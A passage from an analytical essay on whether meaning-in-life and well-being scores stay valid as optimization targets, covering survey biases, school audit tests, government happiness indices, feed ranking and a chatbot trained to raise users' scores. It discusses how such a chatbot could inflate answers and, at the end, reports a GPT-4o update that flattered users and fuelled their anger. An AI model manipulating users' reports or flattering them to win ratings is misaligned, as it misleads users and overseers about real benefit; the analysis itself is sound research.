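Because this record is mixed, it is unclear how easily everyday influences change people's answers. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* points out that well-being ratings are fairly stable over time, which would be strange if people made them up from whatever was on their minds. Replication Index, a blog critical of much psychological research, argues that mood experiments show only that mood can sway answers, because researchers induce a mood and then ask their questions immediately. In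 an ordinary survey, people's moods differ for many reasons and may have little effect on the average.

This is a good defence of ordinary surveys, but not of a questionnaire whose scores a chatbot is trained to raise. A chatbot that talks to someone just before they rate their life is in much the same position as the experimenter, and it can also try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that work. Failed replications offer some protection because they show that many supposed influences are weak or imaginary, but a few real ones are enough for training to exploit. Sending the questionnaire several days after a conversation would remove the shortest-lived effects.

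### When people change their standards

Response shift occurs when someone's answers change because their standards, or their understanding of the question, have changed. Suppose a widower marks 3 out of 7 for "I have a good sense of what makes my life meaningful". He joins a weekly bereavement group, where he meets people who are struggling more than he is. Eight weeks later he marks 5. His days are the same as before, but he now compares himself with the group instead of his married friends. Or perhaps the group's leader has persuaded him that tending his garden, which he hadn't thought of when he first answered, counts as a source of meaning.

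People's standards can also rise, which can hide a gain. A student who takes a course on the great philosophers may come to understand her life better, yet rate her understanding lower because she has learned how much there is to understand. Something similar may have happened in the study by Eisele and colleagues. In interviews, 32 of 50 students said that taking part had made them more aware of their emotions, but the students' average rating of their emotional awareness fell from 3.76 to 3.49 out of 7. Perhaps they had begun to notice how often they had been unaware, though they may also have been tired of the question.

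Researchers sometimes check for response shift by asking people at the end to rate again how things were at the start. If the widower now thinks he was already a 5 when he joined the group, his standard has probably changed rather than his sense of meaning. This method relies on people remembering their past selves accurately and judging them fairly. Someone who has spent eight weeks in a group may want to believe it helped, and so may remember being worse off than he was.

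Response shift is harder to dismiss as an error than a passing good mood is. If meeting other bereaved people made the widower feel more at home in his own life, the meaning he feels has increased, even though it happened through comparison. But his score would look the same if he had only learned to use higher numbers for the same feeling. Daily reports of how he experiences his time in the garden might help distinguish the two, although repeated questions can themselves change meaning for the people answering. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review of such methods, notes that researchers have paid little attention to this possibility.

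### Programmes that try to raise meaning

Therapists and teachers have tried for decades to raise people's sense of meaning, and often measure their success with the same kinds of questionnaire. In 2018 the psychologists Joel Vos and Deborah Vitali pooled 60 trials of meaning-centred therapies. Quality of life improved by more than one standard deviation between the start and end of treatment, a very large effect. But fewer than half of the trials were randomized, and the before-and-after change also includes any natural recovery, initial elevation and changes in people's standards.

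A comparison group removes much of this, but the result then depends on what that group receives. People on a waiting list get no attention and may be disappointed, so almost any treatment looks good beside them. Comparing two treatments is a harder test because both groups get a sympathetic listener and a reason to expect improvement. In a trial with 321 patients who had advanced cancer, the psychiatrist William Breitbart and colleagues compared a therapy focused on sources of meaning with both enhanced usual care and ordinary supportive therapy. The meaning-focused therapy improved five of seven outcomes more than enhanced usual care did, by between 0.1 and 0.34 standard deviations. It did better than supportive therapy on only two, quality of life and sense of meaning.

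Sense of meaning was therefore one of the outcomes that responded to the content of the therapy and not only to the attention patients received. But the patients had also spent weeks learning to talk about their lives in terms of meaning, which could have affected how they answered. The effect of putting an authoritarianism scale before the meaning questions (0.15) falls within the range for a full course of therapy. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different scales and very different people, but it suggests that changing someone's answers can take far less effort than helping them.

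*The Influence of State Authenticity on the Sense of Meaning in Life* describes exercises that encouraged middle school students to be themselves. Afterwards, the students reported both more meaning in their lives and more searching for it. Students who have just done such exercises in class can probably guess which answers their teachers hope for.

*Efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well being* compared exercises such as gratitude lists and letters with four control activities in two experiments. The exercises reliably increased positive emotion and reduced negative emotion, but their effect on life satisfaction was less consistent. Overall judgments of life may therefore be harder to change with a short exercise than feelings are. The experiments did not establish whether the same is true of judgments of meaning.

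Self-reports are especially prone to bias when people know which treatment they are getting. *FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective and May Impede Natural Recovery*, a critical review of an online treatment for chronic fatigue, cites a meta-analysis of more than 1,300 medical trials. In trials where patients knew their treatment, results based on subjective outcomes were more biased than those based on objective ones. Patients may also report improvement because they put in a lot of effort or know what the therapist hopes to hear. The problem is worse for a therapy that aims to change how patients think about their symptoms, because its success is hard to distinguish from response shift.

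People know when they are discussing the meaning of their life, so trials of therapists and chatbots both have this problem. Reports from friends and records of behaviour would help, but trials of meaning programmes seldom collect them. The large gains in these trials are mostly in patients' own reports, and it is not clear how much other people would notice.

### What people do when a high score pays

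People can also change their answers to get something they want. Psychologists have studied this mainly with personality questionnaires, which employers use to choose staff. In the simplest experiments, they ask some people to answer honestly and others to make the best possible impression. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones found that people told to look good raised their scores on the main personality traits by roughly half to nearly one standard deviation.

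Real job applicants shift their scores less. Scott Birkeland and colleagues pooled studies comparing job applicants with people who had nothing to gain, and found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability. The difference was much smaller for extraversion, which matters less in many jobs. Applicants seem to exaggerate the qualities they think employers want. Some of the difference may be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs.

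Joyce Hogan and colleagues found less sign of faking among more than 5,000 job applicants who reapplied six months after an employer rejected them. The applicants had a clear reason to improve their answers, but few of their scores changed much. They may have been honest both times, or they may have exaggerated as much as they dared the first time.

None of these studies used a meaning scale. Faking a high score on one would be easy, since anyone can see that "My life has a clear sense of purpose" is the favourable answer. When Steger and colleagues validated the MLQ, students' presence scores were almost unrelated to their desire for approval, but those students gained nothing from a high score. An employee whose manager sees the results, or a patient who wants to leave hospital, has a reason to exaggerate. Citizens may also have a reason if they expect a survey to affect public spending.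 Most users of a coaching chatbot would have less to gain, though some might grow fond of it and give high ratings out of loyalty.

### The audit test

Schools are the closest existing model for testing whether a meaning scale survives optimization. Many American states and districts reward or penalize schools according to their pupils' test scores. To find out whether rising scores reflect learning, education researchers compare them with scores on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that has no consequences and teachers do not prepare pupils for.

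A maths test contains perhaps 40 of the thousands of questions it could ask. Pupils who learn to work with fractions should do better on any sensible set of fraction questions. But a teacher might notice that the state's test always draws fractions as slices of a circle, and drill the class in counting slices. Scores on that test would then rise, but the pupils might do no better on a test that uses number lines. Teachers can also raise scores by dropping topics that the test rarely covers, or by cheating.

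The audit has four steps:

1. Choose a second test that covers the same subject but uses different questions and formats.
2. Give it to the same pupils, or to random samples of the same population, at the beginning and end of the period, and attach no reward to the result.
3. Convert the gains on both tests into standard deviations so that they are comparable.
4. Divide the gain on the audit test by the gain on the high-stakes test.

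If the high-stakes score rises by 0.6 standard deviations and the audit score by 0.15, only a quarter of the gain has carried over to the audit. In that case the high-stakes test has largely failed, even if it is as reliable as before.

A 1991 study by Daniel Koretz and colleagues followed a large school district that had replaced one commercial maths test with another. In the first year of the new test, third-graders' average score dropped by about half a school year. Within a few years it had returned to its level on the old test. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, whose pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had before the change. Apparently the district had gained nothing in maths over those years, and its teachers had become good at preparing pupils for one test and then for the other.

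Koretz and Sheila Barron later used the same method in Kentucky, which paid schools for raising scores on the state test. Over two years, fourth-graders' reading scores on that test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Their reading scores did not rise on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for their schools. Maths scores rose on both tests, so some of the improvement was probably real, but the gains were about four times as large on the state test.

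An audit test can show a smaller gain for innocent reasons. The two tests may emphasize different topics, and pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. Low effort is less of a problem because the audit compares two points in time, so the gain stays about the same if pupils try equally little on both occasions. Researchers can deal with differences in content by comparing the tests question by question to see whether the gains come from topics that both tests cover.

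A developer could audit a coaching chatbot in the same way. The presence scale would be the high-stakes test, and researchers could use friends' opinions of the users and of a comparison group as the audit. Surveying different randomly chosen users at the beginning and end would prevent repeated questioning from affecting the result. Researchers would need about 700 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

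The result would be harder to judge than in a school, because friends notice only part of what a person feels. Their ratings would rise less than the user's own even if the whole gain were real. Suppose research on people who have found a vocation shows that friends' ratings rise by 0.4 standard deviations when the person's own sense of meaning rises by 1. If users' scores then rise by 0.6, a fully real gain should raise their friends' ratings by 0.24. If the friends' ratings rise by 0.15, about 63 percent of the gain could be real, rather than the 25 percent found by dividing 0.15 by 0.6. Without an estimate like the 0.4, auditors could tell that friends had noticed something, but not how much of the gain to believe.

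Using a second questionnaire for the audit would create the opposite problem, because a more positive view of life would raise both scores and make the gain look more real than it was. Maths tests largely avoid this problem, since being in a good mood does not help a child work out the answers.

Like any held-out measure, an audit works only while nobody is trying to raise its score. If a company advertised the ratings from users' friends, or released only chatbot versions that scored well on them, it would have a reason to encourage users to tell their friends how much purpose they had found. Outside researchers would therefore need to run the audit and change its measures from time to time.

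## What governments learned from happiness and well-being metrics

Governments have collected well-being scores for decades, and a few have promised to govern by them. A minister who wants credit for a happier country has some of the same reasons to raise a score as a company that sells a coaching chatbot. In American schools, where money and jobs depended on test scores, the scores rose much faster than learning did. Far less has usually depended on national happiness figures, so they provide only limited evidence about whether well-being measures stay accurate when people have strong reasons to raise them.

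### Well-being as a goal of policy

The economist Richard Layard has argued for more than twenty years that governments should try to make people happier. "All government policy should be targeted at people's wellbeing," he said in a July 2026 statement from the World Wellbeing Movement (2026), a campaign group he co-founded.

The main argument for measuring well-being is that national income is only a means to better lives. A new bypass adds to output by shortening journeys, but output also rises when people living beside the road have to buy double glazing to keep out the noise. Both count as gains in national income, but they might not show up as gains if those people were surveyed about their lives.

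Life satisfaction scores can also reveal losses that prices don't reflect. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its official guide to assessing spending proposals, notes that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, by more than their lower income explains. Officials who valued a training scheme only by the wages it added would therefore undervalue it.

In 2019 Layard, Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and Christian Krekel proposed judging a new regulation by adding up its effects on everyone's happiness. The economist Alois Stutzer rejects this rule in *Happiness and Public Policy* (2019) but agrees that life satisfaction scores are a better guide to people's welfare than income-based measures. The two sides disagree about what would happen to the scores if governments tried to maximize them.

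### Turning answers into pounds

British officials can put a monetary value on life satisfaction using the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to the government's background paper on the guidance, the bottom of the range is consistent with the value officials already put on a year of healthy life. The top comes from research on what people would pay for higher life satisfaction.

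In the Treasury's example, a randomized trial finds that a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person per year. Suppose that 500 people take part and the programme costs £1.5 million. Leaving out the discount that officials apply to later years, the total benefit is

500 × 0.2 × 2 × £13,000 = £2.6 million

and the programme looks worth funding. But if half of the 0.2 points came from participants wanting to please the organizers, the real benefit would be £1.3 million, which is less than the cost. The formula treats both halves alike, so the result is only as good as the evidence behind the 0.2. The Treasury tells officials to put most trust in well-designed randomized trials and natural experiments, and almost none in very small trials of trivial interventions.

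Meaning has little place in this calculation. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people four questions about their well-being, including how far they feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The worthwhile question is the closest the UK's official statistics come to measuring meaning in life, although it doesn't cover whether people's lives make sense to them. The Treasury classes the question as eudaimonic and recommends no standard way to convert eudaimonic scores into money. A project that made people feel the things they do are more worthwhile would therefore add to the total in pounds only if it also raised their life satisfaction.

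The best calculations of this kind use answers that people gave for other reasons. To estimate how much floods harmed customers of Anglian Water, a company in the east of England, researchers matched answers from a national survey to flood records. The Treasury later applied its value for a WELLBY to their results and put the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property. When researchers instead asked customers what they would pay to reduce the risk, the figure was £101,500. The Scottish Government has valued moves from unemployment into work in a similar way, using results from a survey of British households.

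People in the national survey had no reason to exaggerate, because they did not know that anyone would use their answers to put a value on drains. Customers who are asked what they would pay to prevent floods can easily guess why, and the Treasury warns that this can bias their answers. The national survey would lose this advantage if residents learned that low satisfaction scores brought better drains.

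### The argument from incentives

The economists Bruno Frey, Alois Stutzer and Jana Gallus expect this kind of problem wherever happiness becomes an official goal. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, accept that happiness surveys normally work well, because people answer truthfully and random influences such as the weather cancel out in a large sample. But once a government stakes its reputation on the average, each answer becomes a little like a vote. A left-wing woman under a right-wing government can express disapproval by reporting less satisfaction than she feels, and a supporter can report more. Neither faces any consequence except perhaps a bad conscience, since nobody can check their answers.

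Frey and Gallus do not predict whether the average would be too high or too low, because that depends on how many people exaggerate in each direction. Suppose supporters and opponents of the government each make up 40 percent of the population. Supporters add half a point to their answers, and opponents subtract half a point, so the average is correct. If a scandal then turns a quarter of the supporters into opponents, the average falls by 0.1 points, although nobody's life has changed.

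People may also misreport their happiness to get money. Frey and Stutzer (2011) point out in *The use of happiness research for public policy* that if a government sent extra funds to its least happy regions, residents could attract support by claiming to be less happy than they are.

People might lie to influence a national average even though one answer barely changes it, just as millions of people vote even though one vote barely changes the result. Political views can also affect answers when people aren't trying to influence the result. Husser and Fernandez (2015) ran five survey experiments on a standard American question that asks people how happy they are "these days". They found that answers were far more likely to reflect satisfaction with the state of the world than with people's own lives. The ONS asks about "your life", which should reduce this problem.

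Governments have more ways to distort average life satisfaction than citizens do. In *Political economy of happiness* (2013), Frey and Gallus describe what officials could do at each stage of a survey. They could hold it in spring or on Valentine's Day. They could ask about life satisfaction before politics, because people tend to report lower satisfaction when the political questions come first. They could leave out prisoners and mentally ill people. They could send reminders to contented people who failed to reply, but not to people in areas of high unemployment. They could then discard very low answers as insincere. If the average was still disappointing, the government could introduce a different index and present it as an improvement.

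Switching to a different measure may be the easiest way for a government to improve its ranking, because officials need not falsify anything. *World's happiest countries* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Finland ranks first for life satisfaction, while a rival survey ranks Indonesia first. A government could choose whichever measure suited it and defend the choice on scientific grounds.

Frey, Stutzer and Gallus base their case mainly on incentives and on manipulated economic statistics. In the 1980s, the British government switched its official unemployment count from people registered as unemployed to people claiming benefits. Every later restriction on benefits reduced the count, whether or not anyone had found work. Critics noted that all but one of the many changes to the figures had lowered them. In Argentina, the official inflation rate was 9.7 percent when outside reports put it close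 to 24 percent.

These cases show that elected governments will manipulate numbers that matter to them, but not that any government has manipulated a happiness index. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that there is little research on how much governments manipulate data of any kind. Their conclusion that a happiness index "can no longer be trusted" once it becomes a policy goal is therefore a prediction. It also concerns an extreme case where happiness is the government's main goal and voters judge the government by the index.

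Layard recommends targeting well-being partly because it is "the way for a government to get re-elected". Frey and Gallus think this same incentive would lead politicians to manipulate the figures. Who is right depends on what voters respond to. If people vote according to how their own lives are going, a government can gain only by improving those lives, but if they rely on the published average, manipulating it can win votes.

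Stutzer also argues that, even if nobody distorted the index, maximizing reported happiness would reduce citizens to "metric stations" that supply data but have no say. He cites an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, where either representatives or all the villagers chose local development projects. Both methods led to much the same projects, but villagers who had voted directly were far more satisfied with the choice. Citizens would lose this benefit if their government consulted only happiness statistics.

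### Bhutan's thresholds

Bhutan has described Gross National Happiness as its goal since the 1970s, and its 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. The Gross National Happiness index covers much more than how happy people feel. *Beyond GDP*, from OPHI, the Oxford research centre whose statistical method the index uses, describes 33 indicators in nine domains, including psychological well-being, health, time use, culture, governance and living standards.

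The index is built in four steps:

1. Each indicator has a threshold for having enough. Alkire (2022) gives the example of six years of education. Anything above the threshold earns no extra credit.
2. Each person gets a percentage, which is the weighted share of indicators on which they have enough.
3. People with at least 66 percent count as happy.
4. The index combines the share of people who are happy, H, with the average percentage among everyone else, A:

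GNH = H + (1 − H) × A

In 2022, 48.08 percent of people counted as happy and the rest averaged 57.89 percent. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies therefore calculated the index as 0.4808 + 0.5192 × 0.5789 = 0.781. It had been 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015. The share of the population in each group changed as follows:

| Group | Percentage needed | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy | 77 or more | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
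| Extensively happy | 66 to 76 | 32.6% | 35.0% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly happy | 50 to 65 | 48.7% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| Unhappy | Below 50 | 10.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% |

The 66 percent line would give an optimizer an easy target. A farmer with 65 percent contributes 0.65 to the index's average, but one more percentage point would raise his contribution to 1. Raising his neighbour from 50 to 65 percent would probably take much more work and would add only 0.15. Helping someone already above 66 percent would add nothing. A government that cared only about the index would look for people just below the line and neglect those who had least.

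Bhutan does not appear to have done this. Between 2015 and 2022, the unhappy group shrank by about a quarter, so the improvement was not confined to people near the line. BBS (2023), the national broadcaster, also reported significant falls in healthy days, political participation, cultural participation and observance of Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette. Because the researchers published the separate indicators, anyone could see which ones had worsened while the index rose.

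Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6 percent of Bhutanese felt happy, although Bhutan's index counts only 48.1 percent as happy. Both figures come from the same survey answers, but the higher one includes everyone outside the lowest group.

Bhutan's surveys have been infrequent, and a small change in the index brings no automatic reward or penalty. But the centre that produced *GNH 2022* is part of the government whose record the index reflects. Reporting a happier public is good publicity for that government, so there is some pressure for the index to rise. The published results include no held-out measure, so they cannot show how much this pressure affected people's answers.

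Gross National Happiness has influenced policy in Bhutan more directly through the checklist officials used to score draft policies than through its survey. In a widely told account, most members of a committee favoured joining the World Trade Organization, but most voted against it after working through the checklist. They were relying on their own judgment of how membership would affect the country, not on survey scores.

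### Fifteen years of British scores

Average life satisfaction in the UK has fallen since 2019, so any attempt by British governments to inflate it has had little success. The average was 7.7 out of 10 in early 2019, fell to 7.3 in early 2021 during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 7.5 by early 2026, according to the ONS's September 2026 bulletin on headline well-being. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) warns of a "lost decade" for well-being. It compares the 0.2-point fall since 2019 with the average drop of 0.7 points associated with losing a job or a spouse.

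Answers to the "worthwhile" question have changed even less. The ONS's June 2026 bulletin reports that 3.9 percent of adults gave low scores in late 2025, with no significant change over one year or five years. Scores differ more between groups. The English Housing Survey for 2024–25 found averages of 8.0 among homeowners, 7.5 among private renters and 7.3 among social renters. Few government policies could raise the overall average quickly.

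Well-being has influenced official guidance more than decisions. Maclennan (2018), in *Treasury Green Book and wellbeing*, welcomed a new edition of the *Green Book* that made well-being the explicit aim of appraisal. But the 2026 edition lists well-being valuation as one method among several and says that the government does not choose projects solely by their benefit-cost ratio. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury would update its 2021 well-being guidance. According to Hansard, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the new *Green Book* and announced no update.

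Some of the institutions behind the figures have also closed or cut back. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which collected evidence for policymakers, closed in April 2024. In February 2026 the ONS announced that it would update its main well-being dashboard once a year instead of every quarter, so it could concentrate on core statistics such as GDP and prices. Research Live reported that the ONS would also stop developing new "Beyond GDP" statistics and work on understanding the impact of AI instead.

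No minister's job or department's budget depends on the average "worthwhile" score. The scores have remained believable for fifteen years, but with so little at stake, they have not been tested as a target.

### Budgets, smiley faces and happy cities

New Zealand's government called its 2019 budget the Wellbeing Budget. Ministers seeking money had to explain how their proposals would advance priorities such as improving mental health and reducing child poverty. Mental health received NZ$1.9 billion. The government drew on a dashboard of many indicators, but no payment depended on an average score, so there was little reason to distort the average. It is hard to tell how much the approach changed spending, because an official inquiry had already called for better mental health services in 2018. The coalition that took office in late 2023 dropped the label and called its 2025 budget the Growth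 Budget.

The United Arab Emirates gave more weight to its scores. It appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016, and Dubai set a target of 95 percent happiness for 2021. Dubai's "happiness meter" asked people who had just used a public service to tap a happy, neutral or sad face. This measured satisfaction with services such as driving licence renewal, which has little to do with whether life is meaningful. In 2019 the prime minister publicly named the country's five worst government service centres and ordered new managers for them. A manager under such pressure has good reason to improve the service, but also to invite only customers who seem happy to tap the screen. Without independent surveys of the same customers, a rising score could reflect either. The government abolished the separate happiness post in 2020 and moved its work to another ministry.

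Fear can distort answers too. According to press reports from 2016, Dubai's police sent residents a message asking whether they were happy and said they would telephone people who answered no. The police may have wanted to help, but an unhappy foreign worker whose visa depended on his employer might well have answered yes to avoid the call. Frey and Gallus restrict their analysis in *Political economy of happiness* to democracies, where dissatisfied citizens can safely say so.

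In China, officials' careers depend partly on meeting targets set by higher levels of government. The city of Jiangyin adopted a happiness index in the mid-2000s. Guangdong, the country's most populous province, followed in 2011 with a "Happy Guangdong" campaign and an index that combined official statistics with survey answers. The campaign lost prominence after Wang Yang, the party secretary who had led it, left the province in 2012.

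The clearest example of distorted answers comes from a related survey. In 2009, Chinese newspapers reported that officials in Qidong, a city in Jiangsu province, had given residents model answers before a telephone survey on whether the area had become "moderately prosperous". The model answers reportedly included what income to report and that residents were satisfied with local conditions. The survey was not a happiness index, but the case shows how easily officials can coach people when they know a survey is coming and need a good result.

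### Do safeguards protect the scores?

Frey and Stutzer suggest having an institution independent of government, much like a central bank, measure well-being, but say this remains to be tested. The UK has something close to this arrangement, with an independent regulator deciding which statistics meet the standard for accreditation. In October 2024 the ONS stopped treating figures from its Annual Population Survey, the source of its well-being estimates, as accredited because of problems with the survey. By May 2026 it again labelled its quarterly well-being figures as accredited.

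Ministers find it harder to change samples or discard answers when the statistics office is independent. Outsiders can also afford to repeat the surveys. If a government reported an average of 8 and a university survey found 7, people would ask why. But a second survey would not expose citizens who misreported for political reasons, since they could give the same answers to both.

Stutzer knows of no way to measure well-being that makes telling the truth each respondent's best strategy, but researchers have tried paying people to answer honestly. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) tested the Bayesian truth serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The payments made no difference in an ordinary survey, which suggests that people were already answering carefully. When an answer was filled in by default, the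 payments made people less likely to be swayed by it. These results don't show how well payments would work on people who stood to gain from a false answer.

Frey and Gallus favour using many indicators because politicians would find it hard to manipulate all of them, and observers could notice when one moved out of line with the rest. Bhutan's published indicators let observers see that healthy days fell while the overall index rose. But a long list also gives politicians more good news to choose from. The ONS reported in September 2026 that 5.0 percent of adults had low life satisfaction, down from 6.4 percent five years earlier, and that average life satisfaction was still below its 2019 level. A minister could quote the first finding and leave out the second.

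Long lists of measures are also hard to use. In *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*, Heys (2026) explains that the UK's dashboard had grown from 44 measures to 60 and become "incredibly hard to interpret", partly because the ONS might be able to update only half of them at any one time. The ONS therefore chose seven headline measures to publish quarterly. Life satisfaction represents personal well-being, and the "worthwhile" question is not included.

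By September, the ONS had already replaced greenhouse gas emissions per head on its headline list with the share of energy from low-carbon sources, because it had paused its quarterly emissions figures. The ONS openly explained this practical reason, but a government that wanted to drop an embarrassing measure could give an equally practical one.

Stutzer would keep well-being scores as one of several inputs to public debate and not link them directly to decisions. This is the main difference between a dashboard and a target. A minister who sees on a dashboard that social renters find their lives less worthwhile may ask why and look for other evidence, while one who has promised to raise their average to 7.8 has a reason to prefer whichever method raises it fastest. Dashboards probably protect scores, but mainly by reducing the pressure to raise them, so an organization that wanted to maximize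 a score could not have the same protection.

### How a company differs from a government

Governments optimize a score more slowly and less precisely than AI training does. Bhutan calculated its index three times in twelve years, while a company could test a dozen versions of a chatbot in a month. A ministry usually cannot tell which speech or bus route changed a particular person's answer. It also has to treat people roughly alike. If it ran a survey on Valentine's Day, some respondents would be in a good mood and others would be reminded that they were alone, whereas a chatbot could learn what cheers up each user.

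Stable national scores are therefore weak evidence that the same questions would remain valid as training targets. Evidence of distortion applies more readily to training. If officials could spoil a survey by handing out model answers, a system that talked to every respondent and learned from the results could probably do so more subtly.

Companies could also use most of the methods that Frey and Gallus describe. A developer could send its questionnaire just after a warm conversation, leave out users who had cancelled, or switch to a scale on which its chatbot did better. Opposition parties, journalists and sometimes an independent regulator check government statistics, but perhaps none of them will check a company's internal survey.

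Political motives matter less for chatbot users than for citizens, because few users would rate their own lives lower to punish a software company. But users might give low ratings if they expected to get a more attentive chatbot as a result, much as residents might understate their happiness to attract regional funds.

The flood study suggests a better way to collect the evidence. A developer could randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, and an independent body could then run a general survey about people's lives that included the users who agreed to take part. The survey would not mention the chatbot, and researchers would match the answers to the versions afterwards. Users would have less reason to answer strategically, and the developer could not choose the timing or the questions. The survey would still miss one kind of distortion. If the chatbot had taught a user to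 describe every day as worthwhile, the user would probably say the same to a government interviewer.

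## Social media and chatbots optimized on users' responses

Social media platforms and chatbot developers optimize on people's responses much more intensively than governments do. A platform can reorder a user's feed every time they open it, and a developer can adjust a chatbot using ratings of a huge number of replies. Companies have used likes, comments, short surveys and thumbs-up buttons. These differ from a meaning scale in what people judge and how soon they answer.

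| Signal | What the person judges | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, comments and shares | One post | Seconds |
| Thumbs up or down | One chatbot reply | Seconds |
| Rating after a chat | One conversation | Minutes |
| Survey about content | One post or video | Minutes to days |
| Presence score on the MLQ | Their life as a whole | Whatever the researcher chooses, often weeks |

Quick signals are plentiful, and they arrive soon enough after a post or reply for a company to work out what prompted them. A presence score is harder to learn from. A user who fills in the MLQ at the end of a month may have read a thousand of the chatbot's replies, and the company can't tell from her five answers which replies mattered. It could instead use a model that predicts the presence score from quick signals, and Facebook tried something similar in 2018.

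### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook changed its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Researchers had found that people who talked with friends on social media tended to report higher well-being than people who only scrolled. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, therefore gave product teams a new goal of helping users have more of these interactions. The company asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful. Engineers then built a model to predict which posts would start conversations between friends, and the feed ranked those posts higher.

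Facebook's feed used meaningful interactions as a proxy for well-being, the interactions it could count as a proxy for meaningful ones, and a model's predictions as a proxy for those counts. Even the first proxy was doubtful. People with good friendships may comment more because they have someone to talk to. If so, prompting lonely people to comment would not make them happier.

The Wall Street Journal described the second in 2021, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In Facebook's internal points system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without comment 5, and a substantial comment 30. Interactions between friends counted for more than those between strangers. In simplified form, a post's expected score was

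1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(substantial comment)

where P is the predicted probability of each response. Suppose a photo of a friend's new baby has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a substantial comment. It scores 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post insulting a politician, with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a substantial comment, scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and goes above the baby. The formula treats an argument and a heartfelt exchange alike.

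Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had switched to more negative messages because these now reached more people. In 2020 staff proposed making the feed healthier by no longer boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg accepted this for political and health content but, according to an internal note, would not extend it if that meant a material loss in the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook engineering executive, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to deal with this.

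The Washington Post reported that Facebook at first gave an angry reaction the weight of five likes, the same as other emoji reactions. The company later cut the angry reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

None of this shows that the 2018 change made people less happy. Partnership on AI calls the lack of any public evaluation the project's biggest weakness. It also notes that Facebook accepted some loss of engagement, since a related change to its video product cut time on the site by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day. But the company was also worried that people were posting and commenting less, so it had a reason to count comments besides users' well-being.

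### Asking people about what they see

Some platforms also rank content by users' survey answers. YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. These ratings are closer to considered judgments than clicks are, but viewers are still rating a video rather than their lives.

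Companies can also put engagement ahead of survey answers. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that the most widely seen posts were more often rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and ranked the bad posts lower. This worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company used a weaker version. Any company using a meaning score would face the same conflict if it also wanted people to keep coming back.

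In an independent study, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users to rate posts that the site's algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The posts the algorithm chose contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer its political posts. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but users might have seen more posts from their own side.

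Other teams have used browser extensions to change what people see on social media. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Moving hostile partisan posts down made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and they reported less anger and sadness while scrolling. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time on the sites. So a platform that maximized time spent would have a reason to keep toxic posts even if users felt better without them.

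Changing a feed so that people feel less angry while scrolling may have little effect on broader measures, such as how meaningful they find their lives. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, their overall well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations. Reordering a feed would probably have a smaller effect. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Large platforms could run a study of that size, but such a small gain would be easy to confuse with a change in how people answer. Putting an authoritarianism scale before the meaning questions shifted meaning scores by three times that amount.

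### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

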